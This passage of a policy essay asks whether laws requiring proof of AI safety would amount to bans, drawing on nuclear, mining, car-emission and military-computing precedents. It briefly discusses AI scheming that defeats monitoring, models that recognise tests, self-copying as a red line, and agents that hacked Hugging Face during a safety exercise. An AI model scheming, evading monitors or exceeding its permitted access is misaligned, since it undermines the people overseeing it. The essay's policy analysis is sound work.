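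According to Lee and colleagues, the method is harder to apply to AI than to aircraft or nuclear plants. Engineers build those machines to a specification, and the design stays fixed until the next certification. But an AI product may depend on another company's model that changes without notice. Often there is also no agreed right answer to test against, so developers argue instead that the system is no worse than whatever people used before. Formal methods are only one of the seven kinds of evidence that Lee and colleagues list.

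*Affirmative safety* (2024) would have regulators set numerical limits on risk. In its examples, a developer must show that the risk of a major global threat from AI-enabled biological weapons is below 1 in 100,000, with the same limit for widespread loss of control over AI. The examples don't give a period, which matters because risk adds up across developers and years. If the limit applied to each developer each year, ten developers over ten years could together reach about 1 in 1,000 for each threat.

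The evidence could come from a model's behaviour, its internal workings or how its developers trained it. In one proposed test, the developer receives 100 models that behave identically on a set of inputs and must use their internals to identify which are secretly deceptive, without knowing how many there are. Developers could also offer formal proofs, but *Affirmative safety* finds few such guarantees so far for the most advanced systems. The paper takes the idea of numerical limits from industries such as nuclear power, where American regulators expect a reactor design to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate that figure from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable rates for the ways an AI system might escape control.

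Published safety frameworks fall far short of this standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that developers use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without tying them to measurable conditions, and that their measures against loss of control remain "vastly underdeveloped". Several developers measure their risk against their competitors', so standards could fall across the industry without any company appearing to get worse.

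Some AI safety researchers therefore doubt that companies will be able to show in time that the total risk of an existential catastrophe is no more than, say, 0.25 per cent for AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. The developer would have to protect the model from the best state-backed hackers and rule out scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. Even if all the evidence on scheming looked good and left only a 3 per cent chance of it, the developer would still need to cut that risk twelvefold, through monitoring and other controls that a capable schemer would try to defeat. These researchers also doubt that companies would stop voluntarily, because a pause of several years would ruin a company whose rivals carried on.

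The argument is a forecast based on personal estimates, and AI may speed up safety research more than expected. But if the forecast is right, accepting weaker evidence doesn't by itself remove the ban. A law that demanded a 0.25 per cent case from every developer would keep the most capable systems off the market for years, even if it never mentioned proof. A limit of 5 per cent would be easier to meet, but it would let companies impose a risk on the public that hardly any other industry is allowed to impose. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) reported advice from a meeting of experts that regulators should use numerical risk tiers where they can and systematic qualitative judgement where numbers are inadequate. For the most capable general-purpose systems, numbers would often be inadequate, and the outcome would depend mostly on how strict the assessors were.

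### When is it no longer a proof mandate?

In practice, a proof mandate differs from a law that accepts other evidence in how compliance is checked. A small program can check a proof that a chip stops without a token, or that the probability of a forbidden payment is below one in a billion under a stated model. A law that required such proofs would still be a proof mandate, even if it covered only a few components or tolerated a small probability of failure. No program can check whether a study of amateurs was realistic, or whether 3 million test questions resemble what users will ask. If the law accepts that kind of evidence, a person has to decide whether it is good enough, and a chip can't enforce the rule without that person's signature.

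By this standard, Aguirre's tier 3 is a licensing rule. Elsewhere in his scheme, proof is one way to avoid strict liability and an example of what might justify raising the cap on computing, but he doesn't require it. Harris's rule could be a licensing rule or a proof mandate, depending on whether "prove" means a theorem or evidence that satisfies an official. *Affirmative safety* is not a proof mandate.

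A statute could require machine-checked proofs for the login, the off-switch and the gatekeeper, and a safety case for what the assistant says. Whether the law banned general-purpose AI would then depend only on the safety case. A regulator who accepted "no more harmful than a search engine" as the standard could approve most present assistants, while one who demanded a 1-in-100,000 limit on the chance of catastrophe, and evidence strong enough to support it, could approve few or none of the leading ones.

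## What happened when earlier rules demanded proof that was not yet available?

Governments have written such rules before, for nuclear plants, mines, cars and military computers. Each granted permission, or a top rating, only to those with proof that was very hard or impossible to get at the time. Two of the rules blocked new projects for decades, and one made an industry develop the missing technology.

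### Nuclear plants in California

In 1976 the United States had no permanent place to put used reactor fuel, which stays radioactive for thousands of years. That year California stopped approving new nuclear plants until its Energy Commission could find that a "demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste" existed and that the federal government had approved it. The law (LegalFix, *Section 25524.2*) exempts four reactors at Diablo Canyon and San Onofre. If the commission ever makes the finding, either house of the state legislature can reject it.

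No utility could meet this condition on its own, because developing and licensing a disposal site was the federal government's job. Two utilities sued in 1978. Planning a plant took 12 to 14 years, and one of the utilities, Pacific Gas & Electric, had spent at least $10 million before filing its first notice with the state. The trial court found that the law made further investment "an unreasonable risk" and ruled for the utilities. An appeals court disagreed, and in 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law. The unanimous decision surprised many observers, according to Tarlock's *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (1983).

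Federal law reserves nuclear safety to federal regulators, so California could not lawfully act on safety grounds. The Supreme Court accepted that the state's reason was economic. If storage pools filled up and no permanent site existed, reactors might have to shut down, which would make nuclear power expensive and unreliable. The court concluded that Congress had left states enough authority for nuclear development "to be slowed or even stopped for economic reasons".

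Federal officials faced the same waste problem and made the opposite decision. In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to stop licensing reactors until a method of permanent disposal existed, because it thought that the progress so far, along with temporary storage, was good enough.

In 1982 the Senate added, without debate, a clause to a nuclear waste bill declaring that the bill satisfied any legal requirement for an approved disposal technology. The House of Representatives left the clause out so that the bill would not override state laws such as California's. If the clause had survived, Congress would have met California's condition on paper, even though no permanent disposal site had a licence.

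The waste condition was not the only obstacle to new plants. The utilities told the Supreme Court that they would not plan any until courts had also struck down much of the rest of the state's procedure for approving power plants. But the condition has lasted for fifty years. *Ensuring Power Reliability in California* (2026), published by the Independent Institute, a think tank that wants the state to repeal the condition, still describes it as a ban.

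### Mines in Wisconsin

Copper, zinc and several other metals often occur in sulfide ore. When air and water reach the broken rock, they can form acid, which washes heavy metals into streams and groundwater. In 1998 the state responded with *1997 Wisconsin Act 171* (Wisconsin Legislature, 1998), which became known as the "prove it first" law. An applicant for a sulfide mine had to point to a similar mine in the United States or Canada that had run for at least 10 years without polluting water, and to one that had been closed for at least 10 years without polluting it. Damage counted as pollution if it led to an official order or an agreed fine, even if the company admitted nothing.

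This test was far more precise than California's, because a company could look for an example in the records of existing mines. Regulators made the search easier by letting a company use different mines for the two halves of the test, according to the Sierra Club's *History and background*. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the law, reports that legislators passed it by 29 votes to 3 and 91 to 6. It also cites a reviewer of a 1997 study of candidate mines, who concluded that the study had found none that met all the criteria.

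Wisconsin regulators never made a final finding that any applicant had met the law's requirement. Critics therefore called the law a de facto ban, as Wisconsin Public Radio's *Gov. Walker Signs Bill Lifting Mining Moratorium* (2017) reported. The Sierra Club replied that the law only set a permit condition. I think both were right, because a permit condition works as a ban when no applicant is found to meet it.

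The law also made it very hard for new technology to qualify. A mine that opened in 1998 with better methods, ran for ten years and then closed could not have passed both halves of the test until 2018. Governor Scott Walker, who had voted for the law as a legislator, signed its repeal on 11 December 2017. According to Clean Wisconsin, another group that had backed the law, he argued that better technology had largely removed the risk of pollution. If he was right, companies would still have had to wait years to prove it under the law.

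The new rule requires regulators to find that a mine's technology can comply with existing environmental law, according to InfoSuperior's *Wisconsin Sulfide Mining Ban Eliminated*. Regulators therefore rely on a prediction about the proposed mine instead of the record of an old one. The repeal passed the Senate by only 19 votes to 14, and in the 2021–22 session some legislators introduced a bill to restore the rules on sulfide mining.

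### Cars that nobody could yet build

In *Experiments in technology forcing*, Gerard and Lave (2007) define technology forcing as a regulator setting a standard that existing technology cannot meet. The Clean Air Act of 1970 is probably the most famous American example. Before it, federal limits on car exhaust depended on what existing technology could do, and progress was slow. Car buyers were unlikely to speed it up. Johnson writes in *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* that the president of the automotive engineers' society supported the 1970 law because customers would not choose to pay more for cleaner cars.

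The Act required 1975 models to emit at least 90 per cent less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide than the 1970 rules allowed. Regulators set the limits at 0.41 grams a mile for hydrocarbons and 3.4 for carbon monoxide, measured by a set test procedure over a car's first 50,000 miles. The head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could delay the limits by one year if a manufacturer had tried in good faith to meet them, the technology was not available and the delay was essential to the public interest. One senator called this provision a "realistic escape hatch". The National Academy of Sciences would study the technology independently.

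Ford, General Motors, Chrysler, Volvo and International Harvester asked for the extra year in 1972. According to the D.C. Circuit's appeal ruling, *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), one of the 500 or so test cars had met both limits, and none had met them after 50,000 miles. The National Academy of Sciences had found that the technology was not yet available, though it thought that the larger manufacturers might meet the limits in time. The EPA still refused the delay in May 1972 because it predicted that the companies would succeed.

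The prediction was a car's emissions at 4,000 miles multiplied by a factor for wear. Suppose a car emitted 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons a mile at 4,000 miles. For Ford's cars the EPA used a factor of 0.80, so it expected emissions to fall with age. The car would emit 0.24 grams a mile at 50,000 miles and pass easily. The Academy used a factor of 2.5, which gives 0.75 grams, nearly double the limit.

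The court sent the decision back to the EPA. It accepted that officials could base a decision on technology still in development, but they had to show that their method of prediction was reliable. The companies had to show that they couldn't comply, but they didn't have to prove it with near certainty. The judges also thought that wrongly refusing a delay would do more harm than wrongly granting one. They doubted that a year's delay would harm the environment much, and they noted that drivers might keep their old, dirtier cars if the new ones were expensive and ran badly.

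One EPA official had argued the reverse, because the agency could relax the limits later if it wrongly refused a delay but could not recover the lost year if it wrongly granted one. The court replied that relaxing the limits late would punish the company that had worked hardest to meet them. Emission controls made cars perform worse, so if Ford had prepared its factories to meet the limits and the EPA then relaxed them for General Motors, Ford's cars would perform worse than its rival's.

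In April 1973 the EPA granted the extra year and set interim limits. Congress and the agency then granted further delays. A 1977 amendment to the Act required the 90 per cent cut in hydrocarbons from the 1980 model year and in carbon monoxide from 1981, five and six years late. But manufacturers had met the interim limits by the mid-1970s, according to *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program* by MECA, the trade association of companies that make emission controls. They relied on the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust system that turns the pollutants into less harmful gases. Lead in petrol ruins the converter, so from 1974 the government required unleaded petrol for cars that had one.

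### Computers with a mathematical proof

The closest precedent for a proof mandate comes from American military computing. In the 1970s the armed forces wanted computers that could hold classified files and serve people without the clearance to see them. Researchers wrote a mathematical model of what this required. Roughly, a program may not read data above its user's clearance or write anything where people with a lower clearance could read it.

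In 1983 the Department of Defense published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for grading commercial computer systems against requirements of this kind. The highest class, A1, required developers to use formal methods to show that a system's design conformed to the security model. An earlier draft had a higher class, A2, which required proof down to the source code, but the final version reduced it to a speculative section titled "beyond A1". At the time, a specialist could verify perhaps two to six lines of code a day. At four lines a day, a core program of 10,000 lines would have taken one specialist 2,500 working days, and some core programs were much longer.

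Few systems reached A1. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) lists 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, of which four ended in an A1 rating. The two classes with the most ratings, C2 with 32 and B1 with 28, required no proof. Lipner himself cancelled a system intended for an A1 rating at the computer maker Digital Equipment. Engineers there had worked on it for most of the 1980s, but by the time it was nearly ready, many customers had moved from shared computers to workstations, and the company expected too few sales.

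Besides the cost and delay, the security model itself fitted badly with the way people worked. If an officer read a secret message and wanted to send an unclassified reply such as "Received, thank you," the model forbade it, because the program had had access to secret data and might leak some. Lipner describes a Navy experiment with military email in which a system built on the model was almost unusable. Designers could add trusted programs that were exempt from the rules, but the exemptions weakened the proof's guarantee. Faster provers would not have solved this problem, because the specification was precise enough to prove but too strict to use.

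Companies and officials also disagreed about the criteria. One message on the evaluators' discussion forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". In its contract for Autodin II, a secure military network of the late 1970s, the Department of Defense asked for formal specification and verification without adequately defining them. The project led to a court fight over what "formal specification" meant and fell two and a half years behind. The department cancelled it in 1982.

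The government lowered its demands in 1987, when it told agencies that handled national security information to use systems of class C2. The international Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book at the end of the 1990s. In 2014 the American body that runs these evaluations decided that examining whole operating systems did not improve security enough to justify the cost, and began testing only particular features.

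But the Orange Book never made it illegal to sell an unproved computer, so it shows what happens to a demand for proof when customers can easily buy something else. If chips enforced the rule, customers would lose that choice, and developers would have a much stronger reason to produce proofs.

In 1991, Britain's Ministry of Defence issued its own rule, Interim Defence Standard 00-55, which required proof for the systems most critical to safety, according to a chronology in *Shelves of Technical Books*. That same year, the ministry's VIPER chip led to a lawsuit over what "proof" meant. It is unclear how many suppliers complied with the British standard, so it is much weaker evidence than the American one.

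### What separated forcing from banning

The car limits differed from the other rules in several ways that a legislator could have seen in advance.

| Rule | Target | Route to it | Extra time | What people stood to lose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California nuclear law, 1976 | "Demonstrated" disposal, with no agreed test | Proposed methods, none licensed | None | Future plants | Still in force in 2026 |
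| Wisconsin mining law, 1998 | Ten years without pollution, twice | A clean record at mines elsewhere | None | Future mines | No applicant passed; repeal in 2017 |
| Clean Air Act, 1970 | Grams per mile | Catalytic converters in test cars | One year, then more from Congress | New cars | Cleaner cars, five or six years late |
| Orange Book class A1, 1983 | Design proved against a security model | Known, but slow and expensive | Lower classes available | Nothing, as unproved systems stayed on sale | Four ratings by 1998 |

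Carmakers could measure how far they were from the limit. A car that emitted 0.82 grams of hydrocarbons a mile had to halve its emissions. When the full cut proved too hard, regulators could choose a number in between, and Ford had already proposed limits of about half the 1974 levels. A proof certificate passes or fails, but it measures progress towards safety only if somebody has written the right specification, and nobody has one for harmless conversation. A developer of chat assistants therefore couldn't tell how close it was to complying, and a regulator couldn't set a halfway point. In this respect, a mandate for what an assistant says resembles California's law, whose effect depended on the meaning of "demonstrated".

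Rules about an agent's actions are much more like the car limits. A regulator could require proof that an agent obeys a spending limit in the first year, add a rule about confidential files in the next, and count how many rules each product meets.

By 1972, one test car had met both of the Clean Air Act's limits, which had seemed impossible, and engineers broadly agreed on the catalytic converter. They still had to make the converter last, but they could test that by driving. The developer of an AI assistant has no such prototype, because verification tools can fully handle only far smaller networks. Engineers in California also lacked an approved method for disposing of nuclear waste, though they had ideas that included salt deposits, the deep seabed, the ice sheets and even rockets into space. AI has made proofs much easier to produce, which removes one of the obstacles that held back the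 A1 security rating, but it doesn't supply the missing specification.

Researchers, however, have already built working gatekeepers that make AI agents follow rules about payments, files and customer records. A mandate limited to such rules could plausibly push companies to finish and adopt these gatekeepers, as the 1970 Clean Air Act did with the catalytic converter.

California and Wisconsin gave their officials no power to extend deadlines, so only a new law could end the stalemate. The judges in the car case thought that a limited power to grant delays, a "safety valve", makes a strict rule easier to uphold. That power also gave the government information, because manufacturers had to hand over test results to get a delay. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* studies how the hearings and technical assessments of 1972 to 1975 produced knowledge for regulators and others.

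A proof mandate could have such a valve, alongside or instead of the expiry dates and phases that some advocates propose. Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme already includes formal procedures for changing the rules, so people could vote to replace the specification that chips check with an easier one. But the court's warning about Ford would apply. If one company removed half of its assistant's abilities to earn a certificate, and the regulator then relaxed the rule for everyone else, it would have the worst product on the market. Knowing this, companies might all wait for the rule to be relaxed. Criteria fixed in advance, such as the Act's test of good faith, would reduce the problem but not remove it.

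*People would not give up cars.* In theory, the EPA could have shut down the American car industry in 1975. The court wrote that this power "would undoubtedly never be exercised", because about one job in seven depended on car production. The Act's main sponsor expected Congress to step in if a shutdown was near. The court accepted that the law could leave buyers with fewer models and engines, as long as most of them could still get a new car. It also ruled that the 1975 limits did not cover light trucks, which had to haul heavy loads and could not meet them.

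The laws on nuclear plants and mines did not shut down existing operations. When campaigners in California tried to extend the waste condition to plants that were already running, *The California Nuclear Waste Act* (2013), from the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, warned that those plants would have to shut down at once. An earlier version of the proposal failed to reach the 2012 ballot because its sponsors submitted no signatures, according to Ballotpedia's *California "Nuclear Waste Act" (2012)*.

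The effect on assistants would depend largely on whether the law covered products already in use. A law that switched off the assistants people rely on for work would probably end up like the 1975 car limits. Legislators would delay it, or regulators would come under heavy pressure to accept proofs of weak properties. A law that covered only models more capable than today's would take nothing from current users, so few of them would push for repeal, and it could remain a ban for decades, as California's has.

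Officials under such a law might also resist pressure to accept hollow proofs. In nearly twenty years, Wisconsin's regulators never found that an applicant had met the state's requirement, and California's condition has stayed in force under every governor since 1976. But four American cases are too few to settle the matter, and AI companies may have more political influence than mining companies did. AI companies would also face more foreign competition than reactors or mines do, because customers could use models from abroad instead.

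## If the effect is a ban, is that a fault in the law?

California's waste condition has kept new reactors out of the state for fifty years, and opponents of nuclear power have little reason to see that as a defect. A proof mandate that stopped general-purpose AI would get a similarly mixed reception, because people disagree about how dangerous these systems are and whether lawmakers should ban them through a proof requirement.

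### People who would accept the result

Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that their rule would mean giving up neural networks in powerful deployed systems, including today's assistants, and that this is controversial. They accept the loss because a capable adversary might fake test results or persuade an official, but no amount of intelligence can make a correct checker accept a proof of something false. Anyone who wants to be sure that an AGI never lies, escapes or invents a bioweapon must therefore refuse to run any version without a proof.

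They also expect the rule to give companies a reason to meet it. They cite an estimate that the world would spend less than $150 million on AI safety research in 2023, compared with $63 billion on cosmetic surgery. Drug companies pay for clinical trials because they can't sell a medicine without them, and AI companies would pay for safety proofs for the same reason.

Tegmark and Omohundro are right that an adversary can't fool the proof checker, but it can attack the proof's assumptions, as in the rowhammer attacks on computer memory. Their case is strongest when the AI is more capable than the people judging it, so it supports strict rules for AGI much better than it supports withdrawing an assistant that helps with homework.

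*Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) reaches a similar rule by a different argument. Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, told a US Senate forum that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously that a system is safe before releasing it, as makers of reactors, aircraft and medicines do. He conceded that "safe" is too vague a requirement for AI. According to *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety* (Gu 2025), he thinks general-purpose AI can go wrong in too many ways for anyone to define safety easily. He would therefore require proof that a system won't cross red lines, meaning behaviours nearly everyone finds unacceptable. Any system that crossed one would come off the market. Copies of open models would have to register themselves and carry code that lets a regulator shut them down.

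The table combines the examples in the Senate statement with those Russell gave the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026). The assessments in the other two columns follow from the difficulties with specifications and gatekeepers described earlier.

| Red line | What a specification would have to pin down | Prospect of a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Copying itself without permission | Every route by which the model's weights could leave | Good, if engineers verify the system around the model |
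| Breaking into other computers | Which connections are allowed | Good for an agent limited to listed destinations, poor for one with open internet access |
| Posing as a human | What a reader would take for a person | Good for a fixed label on every message, poor for the text itself |
| Revealing classified information | Which facts are secret, in any wording | Poor, and most developers may not see the list |
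| Defaming a real person | Which statements about people are false | Poor |
| Advising terrorists on biological weapons | Which answers would help them | Poor in open conversation |

If the law required literal proof for every row, open-ended assistants would fail. Russell accepts that his red lines are necessary but not sufficient for safety, so even a system that passed could do harm in other ways.

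When companies say they can't comply, Stuart Russell replies that regulators would never accept this excuse from another industry. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), an unofficial summary of a question session, records his analogy of an aviation industry that bred giant birds to carry passengers instead of building aeroplanes. Asked for safety guarantees, the breeders say that they don't know how the birds work, and that the birds keep eating the passengers or dropping them in the sea. Russell suggests that training a huge black box may not be a feasible way to build AI, because it can't support the guarantees people need.

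The analogy with aviation shows why ignorance is a poor defence for a manufacturer. But it exaggerates the danger of present AI products, since most people who use an assistant come to no harm. Aviation regulators could also accept engineering calculations and flight tests instead of a mathematical proof, and companies could build aircraft that passed.

### Is barring unsafe systems less than banning AI?

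David Manheim, an AI risk researcher, rejects the word "ban" for rules of this kind. In an online debate about a pause, he argued that a moratorium on systems that are untested and unsafe by default would cost much less than a ban on the technology. He said that an AI system is only useful if it is safe, and that he would welcome a safe and economically beneficial AGI. His opponent claimed that no government in 150 years had effectively banned a powerful and profitable technology. Manheim gave CFCs as a counterexample. These chemicals, which damaged the ozone layer, had a huge range of uses, and the world replaced them with more expensive alternatives.

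The distinction is sound in principle. A law against selling unsafe cars doesn't ban cars, because safe cars exist. But Manheim himself said that the bar for proving strong AI safe is higher than anyone now considers feasible. Until that changes, no strong system would qualify, so his moratorium would in effect ban them. The CFC precedent also depended on substitutes. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that verified code will be the substitute here, but nobody has produced a verified program that can hold an open-ended conversation.

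Manheim's opponent thought meeting the requirement was ordinary engineering, because engineers could keep adding checks until the measured failure rate was low enough. Manheim agreed that this can work for individual tasks but argued that it can't work for AGI, because nobody can define in advance the full range of outputs a general system should produce. If he is right, a company could comply only by giving up generality, which is one of the things critics mean by a ban.

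Manheim is harsher on red lines than Russell. He supports them only if they are enforced, and compares the present ones to a sign at a shrinking reservoir that forbids drinking below a certain line. Whenever the water gets too low, somebody moves the sign down. A chip that runs only proved code would enforce the red lines, but people could still loosen them by choosing a weaker specification.

### What people would lose

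More than a billion people use AI, most of them through general-purpose assistants. If the mandate covered existing products, these users would lose help with work, study, translation and medical questions on the day it took effect. Most of them have never encountered a serious danger from the product.

Russell argues in Handelsblatt that many of the promised benefits don't need AGI. He cites the models that predict how proteins fold, which won their makers a Nobel Prize in 2024. A proof mandate might well leave room for these models because they are specialised tools for one scientific problem. But a protein model can't explain a tenancy agreement to someone reading it in a second language. General-purpose agents also wrote the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so a ban without a research exemption would take away the best tool for producing the proofs the law requires.

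How much loss is worth accepting depends on the size of the danger, and people's estimates of it differ enormously. According to Stellar Moments, Russell suggested that society might tolerate a one in 100 million chance of human extinction each year. With 8 billion people alive, that is an average of 80 deaths a year. Suppose, for illustration, that general-purpose AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine. Counting only people alive today, a ban would save more lives than the better medicine only if the yearly chance of extinction from AI were above 1 in 8,000.

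Russell told Handelsblatt that Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, puts the risk of extinction between 5 and 50 per cent. Even a 5 per cent risk means an expected 400 million deaths, or 400 years of the imagined medical benefit. Someone who believes that figure will consider the loss of assistants minor by comparison, while someone who puts the risk at one in a million will find the ban absurd. No proof technique will settle that disagreement.

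But these estimates concern future systems that are more powerful than people. Mowshowitz (2026), who is very worried about such systems, writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards in practice solve most of the problems with today's systems. If he is right, a mandate that withdrew every present assistant would do most of its harm where the danger is smallest. That would be a fault even by the standards of people who fear extinction. Applying the mandate only above a threshold would reduce this harm, but the most capable assistants already find and exploit software flaws by themselves, so a threshold that spared all present products might spare some dangerous ones.

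### A ban without the proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a ban, but they say on their website, If Anyone Builds It, that they aren't asking for provably safe AI. They think a proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because people may be wrong about the world that the proof describes. Even if such a proof were possible, they think it probably wouldn't be worthwhile, since they approve of society taking justified risks.

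Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object that a demand for proof makes the danger sound like a small leftover risk. They compare AI to a car heading for a cliff, where complaining about faulty seatbelts would miss the point. They expect superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone by default. Someone who believes this would find it strange to ask a company for a safety certificate. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of *If Anyone Builds It*, they call for an international ban on frontier AI, with monitoring and strict enforcement, and cite the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as partial precedents.

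Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs ControlAI, also wants an open prohibition but aims it at superintelligence. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that export controls and pre-release tests fall far short, because no technical solution that would keep people in control is in sight. Even if someone found one, another company or country could rush ahead without it. He thinks governments could enforce a treaty because the industry is concentrated and satellites can see the data centres. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company builds the lithography machines. He warns that enforcement may be possible for only a few years, because better algorithms and smaller chips could make the work too small to detect.

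Nobody could satisfy an explicit ban on superintelligence with a hollow proof, as they could a proof mandate, and a ban can leave ordinary assistants on sale. But Congress and Parliament would have to define superintelligence before anyone has built it, and some current bills define it so broadly that they might cover existing products. The case for a ban also rests on the forecast that the danger is the default outcome. Proof mandates appeal to people who are less sure of that but still think the burden of proof should fall on the developer.

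### Who would keep the full model?

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, thinks the approach is mistaken because nobody can ensure that a general-purpose device, such as a computer or a pen, will never cause harm. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) criticizes plans to license advanced models, but the argument applies even more to a requirement to prove safety. Howard argues that a company that has to guarantee safety can offer the public only a narrow, controlled service, while its own staff keep the full model and can use it to build better ones, so their lead grows. Everyone who wants power then tries to steal the model or get a job at one of these companies, and a few groups could end up stronger than any state.

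Howard would regulate uses instead. People who did harm with a model would be liable, anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and governments would better protect obvious targets such as chemical laboratories.

Howard's premise is correct if the law requires proof that a system never causes harm, but Russell asks for less than that, and some of the narrower red lines look provable. Howard's warning about power also depends on how the law treats insiders. If no powerful chip would run uncertified models, the companies' own staff couldn't run them either, and nobody would keep an advantage. According to Stellar Moments, Russell argues that checks on the chip avoid concentrating power because they need no central authority. But somebody still has to write the specification that the chips check, and Tegmark and Omohundro's plan needs an exemption for the networks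 that write the verified code. Whoever receives that exemption will have the most capable AI in the world, and the public won't have access to it. Howard's objection is therefore much more serious for a mandate with a research exemption than for a ban without exceptions.

Governments could be the insiders too. Leicht's *Locked Down* warns that security measures could leave intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees" in control of frontier AI, and calls for rules that divide control among agencies, branches of government and outside parties. The worry is plausible. Miotti recounts how the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models, which forced the company to disable both.

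Developing a model can be harmful, contrary to Howard's claim. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face did so during a safety exercise, so a rule that applied only to released products would not have covered them. Unlike a pen, an AI agent can also act when nobody is using it. Howard's point about enforcement is stronger. In 2023 he noted that gamers' graphics cards held more computing capacity than the AI industry used, and that people can train models together over the internet. A law that tried to control all that capacity would have to monitor personal computers. Miotti's proposal depends on such training not yet being practical for the largest models.

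### Testing, with the power to stop a model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offers the main alternative to both requiring proof of safety and banning AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they hold it back when something seems wrong, rather than being fixed like the odds in a roll of dice. On this view, a law should regulate those choices. Amodei proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve AI, and a slower pace at the frontier.

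Amodei wants more than voluntary restraint. In June he wrote that governments should block or reverse the release of models that miss high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But he calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". In the earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also fears that authoritarian states would build the technology first.

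Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a significant delay. But the 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*.

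This approach would leave assistants on sale and still let a government stop a particular model. Its weak point is the claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without argument. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, negotiate, and resume slowly only if the talks failed. Testing also can't distinguish a harmless model from one that recognises tests, as Seth and Sankarapu argued.

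Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Until then it carries on, whereas a law requiring proof of safety would make it wait until the evidence showed that its system was safe. The two rules agree when the evidence is clear. When evidence is missing, as it usually is with new models, carrying on risks a disaster and waiting gives up the benefits.

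### Is it honest to call it a safety standard?

Suppose legislators pass an "AI Safety Certification Act", and every assistant goes off sale a year later. Voters could fairly complain that nobody had asked them whether they wanted to ban assistants. Supporters of an open ban have to defend the loss of the product, whereas supporters of a proof requirement can say they only want products to be safe, and companies then look as if they failed an ordinary inspection. Wisconsin's "prove it first" law on sulfide mining passed by huge majorities, and an open ban probably would not have done as well.

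Russell's Senate statement shows how this can happen without any intention to mislead. He reports that language models have defamed real people, and he proposes removing from the market any system that does so. This implies that the law would remove the leading assistants of the time, but he doesn't draw that conclusion. He compares the rule with the regulation of medicines and aircraft, where many products pass. Tegmark and Omohundro are more candid about neural networks, although they use the medicines comparison too.

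Open debate about a ban is clearly possible. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on bills in the United States and Britain. More than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the British bill, and the government had to answer that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan. If the same lawmakers had asked for "proof of safety", ministers could have agreed without deciding anything about assistants.

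Defenders of the mandate reply that the label "ban" is misleading, because a conditional rule includes the terms for lifting it. A company under such a rule can do research to try to meet those terms, while under a flat ban it could only lobby for repeal. Russell told Handelsblatt that an open letter he had supported was not meant as a demand for a ban, only as a call for AGI to wait until there is a way to make it safe that convinces scientists and has broad public acceptance. Miotti describes a letter, apparently the same one, as a call for a prohibition. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a prohibition can carry conditions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, openly proposes an agreement to stop development until it can proceed safely. Critics say the plan provides no way to end the halt,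 while its defenders point out that it creates an international body that could change the rules.

The main difference between conditions is whether engineers can work out from them what to build. "Prove that no payment leaves without the owner's confirmation" is clear enough for a company to start work tomorrow. Nobody can say what would satisfy "Prove that the assistant is safe", so a developer learns hardly more from it than from a flat ban. Russell's two tests for AGI, scientific agreement and public acceptance, are vague in a different way. People can at least recognise when they have been met, but no single company can meet them alone.

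A ban that lifts once safety is proved can also lift too early. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a proof about a superintelligence may rest on a false picture of the world, a chip could accept a valid certificate for a system that then kills people. An explicit ban would stay in force until a legislature voted to end it. People who fear superintelligence most therefore have a reason to distrust the conditional rule, even though it looks stricter.

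Legislators could answer most of the honesty objection by publishing, before the vote, a list of the products on sale that could not comply on the day the law took effect. California's Legislative Analyst's Office gave a similar warning about working nuclear plants. A legislature that passed a proof mandate after such a warning would have chosen the ban openly, and voters would know who was responsible.
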